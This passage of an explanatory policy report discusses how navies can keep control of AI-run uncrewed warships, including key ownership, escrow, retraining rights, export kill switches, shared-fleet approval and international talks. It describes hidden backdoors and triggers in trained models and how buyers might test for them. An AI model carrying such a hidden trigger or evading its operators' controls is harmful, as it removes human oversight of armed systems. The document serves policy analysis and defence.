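A navy has the most bargaining power before it signs a contract, while several suppliers still want the work. Each of the terms below would reduce the supplier's hold over the Dunlin.

| Contract term | What the navy gains | Cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership of the keys | Nobody can command the ship or update it without the navy's signature | The navy must guard the keys for decades, and losing one could make updates impossible |
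| Right to run and retrain the model | It can remove a refusal or add a new submarine without asking | Of little use without training data and skilled staff |
| Escrow, in which a third party stores the code and weights | It can keep the software going if the supplier fails or withdraws | Yearly fees, and another place for thieves to break into |
| Second supplier | A replacement, and competition on price | Two development programmes to pay for |
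| Independent testing | Experts it trusts can examine the model | Delay, and no proof that the model is clean |
| Notice before changes | Time to test an update or object to a new subcontractor | Slower repairs |
| Exit terms | Data, documents and support while it changes supplier | Hard to enforce against a bankrupt company |

Owning the keys protects the navy best if the ship accepts an update only when both the supplier and the navy have signed it, so that neither can change the software alone. An escrow deposit may be incomplete or years out of date. To check, the navy can pay an engineer to rebuild the software from the deposit and compare the result with what the ship runs. Testing rights should include access to the model's weights, because the better methods for finding backdoors need them.

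A contract also can't override the law in the supplier's home country. If that country's government orders the supplier to cut off foreign customers at once, as the US government did with Anthropic in June 2026, a promise of 90 days' notice won't help, but the navy could keep using the model if it already had a copy and the right and means to run it.

US policy has moved towards stronger rights for the buyer. A Pentagon instruction that took effect on 8 September 2026 requires contracts to include enough intellectual property and data rights for the department to operate, maintain, modify and secure its software over the long term, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CIO Issues Accelerated Mission Software Policy*. Officials must also assess outside components for risks such as foreign influence. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* adds that suppliers of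 AI coding tools must let designated authorities audit the use of those tools, and that software teams must record the models and significant datasets they used.

The same instruction tells officials to look for existing software, including commercial products, before developing their own. That saves time and money, but it may make strong rights to the software harder to get. A company with thousands of customers has little reason to rewrite its licence for one navy, and it may not own every component it sells.

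Suppliers have other reasons to resist. They sell their models and training data, and a customer who can retrain a model may stop paying for updates. A copy held by a navy or an escrow company could leak to a competitor. Suppliers also fear being blamed if a navy retrains a model badly and the ship then hits something. A contract can address this fear by ending the supplier's liability for any model that someone else has changed.

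The extra rights can be worth their price. Suppose they add 5%, or $2 million, to the cost of each $40 million ship, for a total of $40 million across a fleet of 20. Without them, the navy depends on one supplier, which raises its yearly support fee from $2 million to $3 million a ship. That adds $20 million a year for the fleet, so the rights would have paid for themselves in two years. If the supplier would not have raised its fee anyway, the navy has spent $40 million on insurance, which may still be reasonable for armed ships.

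### Shared fleets and foreign customers

Allies that own ships together have to decide whose approval an operation needs. Suppose five countries share 20 Dunlins, and each has an independent 80% chance of supporting a particular operation. If the ships require signatures from all five, the operation goes ahead only 33% of the time. If three are enough, it goes ahead 94% of the time, but ships that a country partly owns may fight in a war it opposes.

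A government that disagrees with a military operation can withdraw its people from shared crewed equipment. In 2011, Germany pulled its personnel out of NATO's shared radar aircraft over the Mediterranean during the Libya campaign. A government sharing an uncrewed fleet has nobody aboard to withdraw, but it could hold a key that recalls its own share of the ships, four in this example. Anyone who stole that key could send a fifth of the fleet home.

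Customers who buy ships outright have less say, because the exporter may keep control of software and support. The Department of Defense directive leaves foreign sales of autonomous weapons to existing reviews of technology security and disclosure. It does not require the seller to tell the buyer what control the seller keeps. The Arms Trade Treaty covers warship exports but mainly addresses what the buyer might do with the ships.

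States could go further by requiring exporters to disclose every remote connection, key, expiry date and update path, or by renouncing remote disabling altogether. Disclosure is a smaller concession for the exporter, and the buyer can check each item on the list. Renunciation would protect the buyer better in a dispute, but nobody could then remotely stop a ship seized by terrorists or a military junta. A disabling switch that needed both governments' keys would help against terrorists, but not against a junta that had taken over the buyer's government and its key.

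### Checking a promise not to disable ships

A buyer can verify parts of such a promise. It can install its own root key and confirm that the ship rejects an update signed only by the exporter. It can test the ship for hidden connections, as the Oslo transport operator tested its buses. If it has the source code, it can build the software itself and compare the result with what is installed.

Hidden hardware is harder to find. The buyer of 12 ships could pick one at random after delivery and take its electronics apart. That ship would certainly contain a secret switch if the exporter had put one in all 12, but there would be only a 50% chance if the exporter had put them in six. Engineers would still have to recognise the switch, which might be a small part of an ordinary chip. The exporter may also refuse an inspection that would reveal how its equipment works.

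A trigger hidden in a trained model is even harder to rule out. The exporter may also know of undisclosed flaws in its software. A buyer can therefore largely check a promise about keys and connections, but must mostly trust the exporter about hidden triggers. A buyer is safer if the exporter gives up its keys than if it keeps them and promises not to use them, because a later government could break the promise.

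### International talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons at the UN in Geneva since 2014, and some have consistently resisted calls to negotiate a binding treaty, according to Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic. In 2019 the participants endorsed guiding principles under which states should consider cyber security, including protection against hacking and false data, when they develop or buy such weapons. The principles are not binding and don't cover who should hold the override keys. Human judgement and control were a central subject of the latest round of talks, which was due to finish in 2026. No treaty on autonomous weapons is in force.

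The summits on military AI have also produced only voluntary commitments. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, a declaration supporting human responsibility and clear chains of command was endorsed by 35 of the 85 countries attending, but not by the United States or China. A separate American-led declaration from 2023 calls for the ability to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. Neither declaration limits an exporter's power to disable the ships it sells.

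A narrower agreement might be easier to reach. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on signals and rules of behaviour to prevent dangerous incidents between their ships, and their navies met regularly to review how the rules were working. States could similarly agree to announce at once when they lose control of an armed uncrewed ship, and to give its last known position. In the hijacking case, country C's frigate might then have had time to move away or prepare its defences. But by sending the warning, country A would also tell country B that the hijacking had worked, so A might hesitate to send it.
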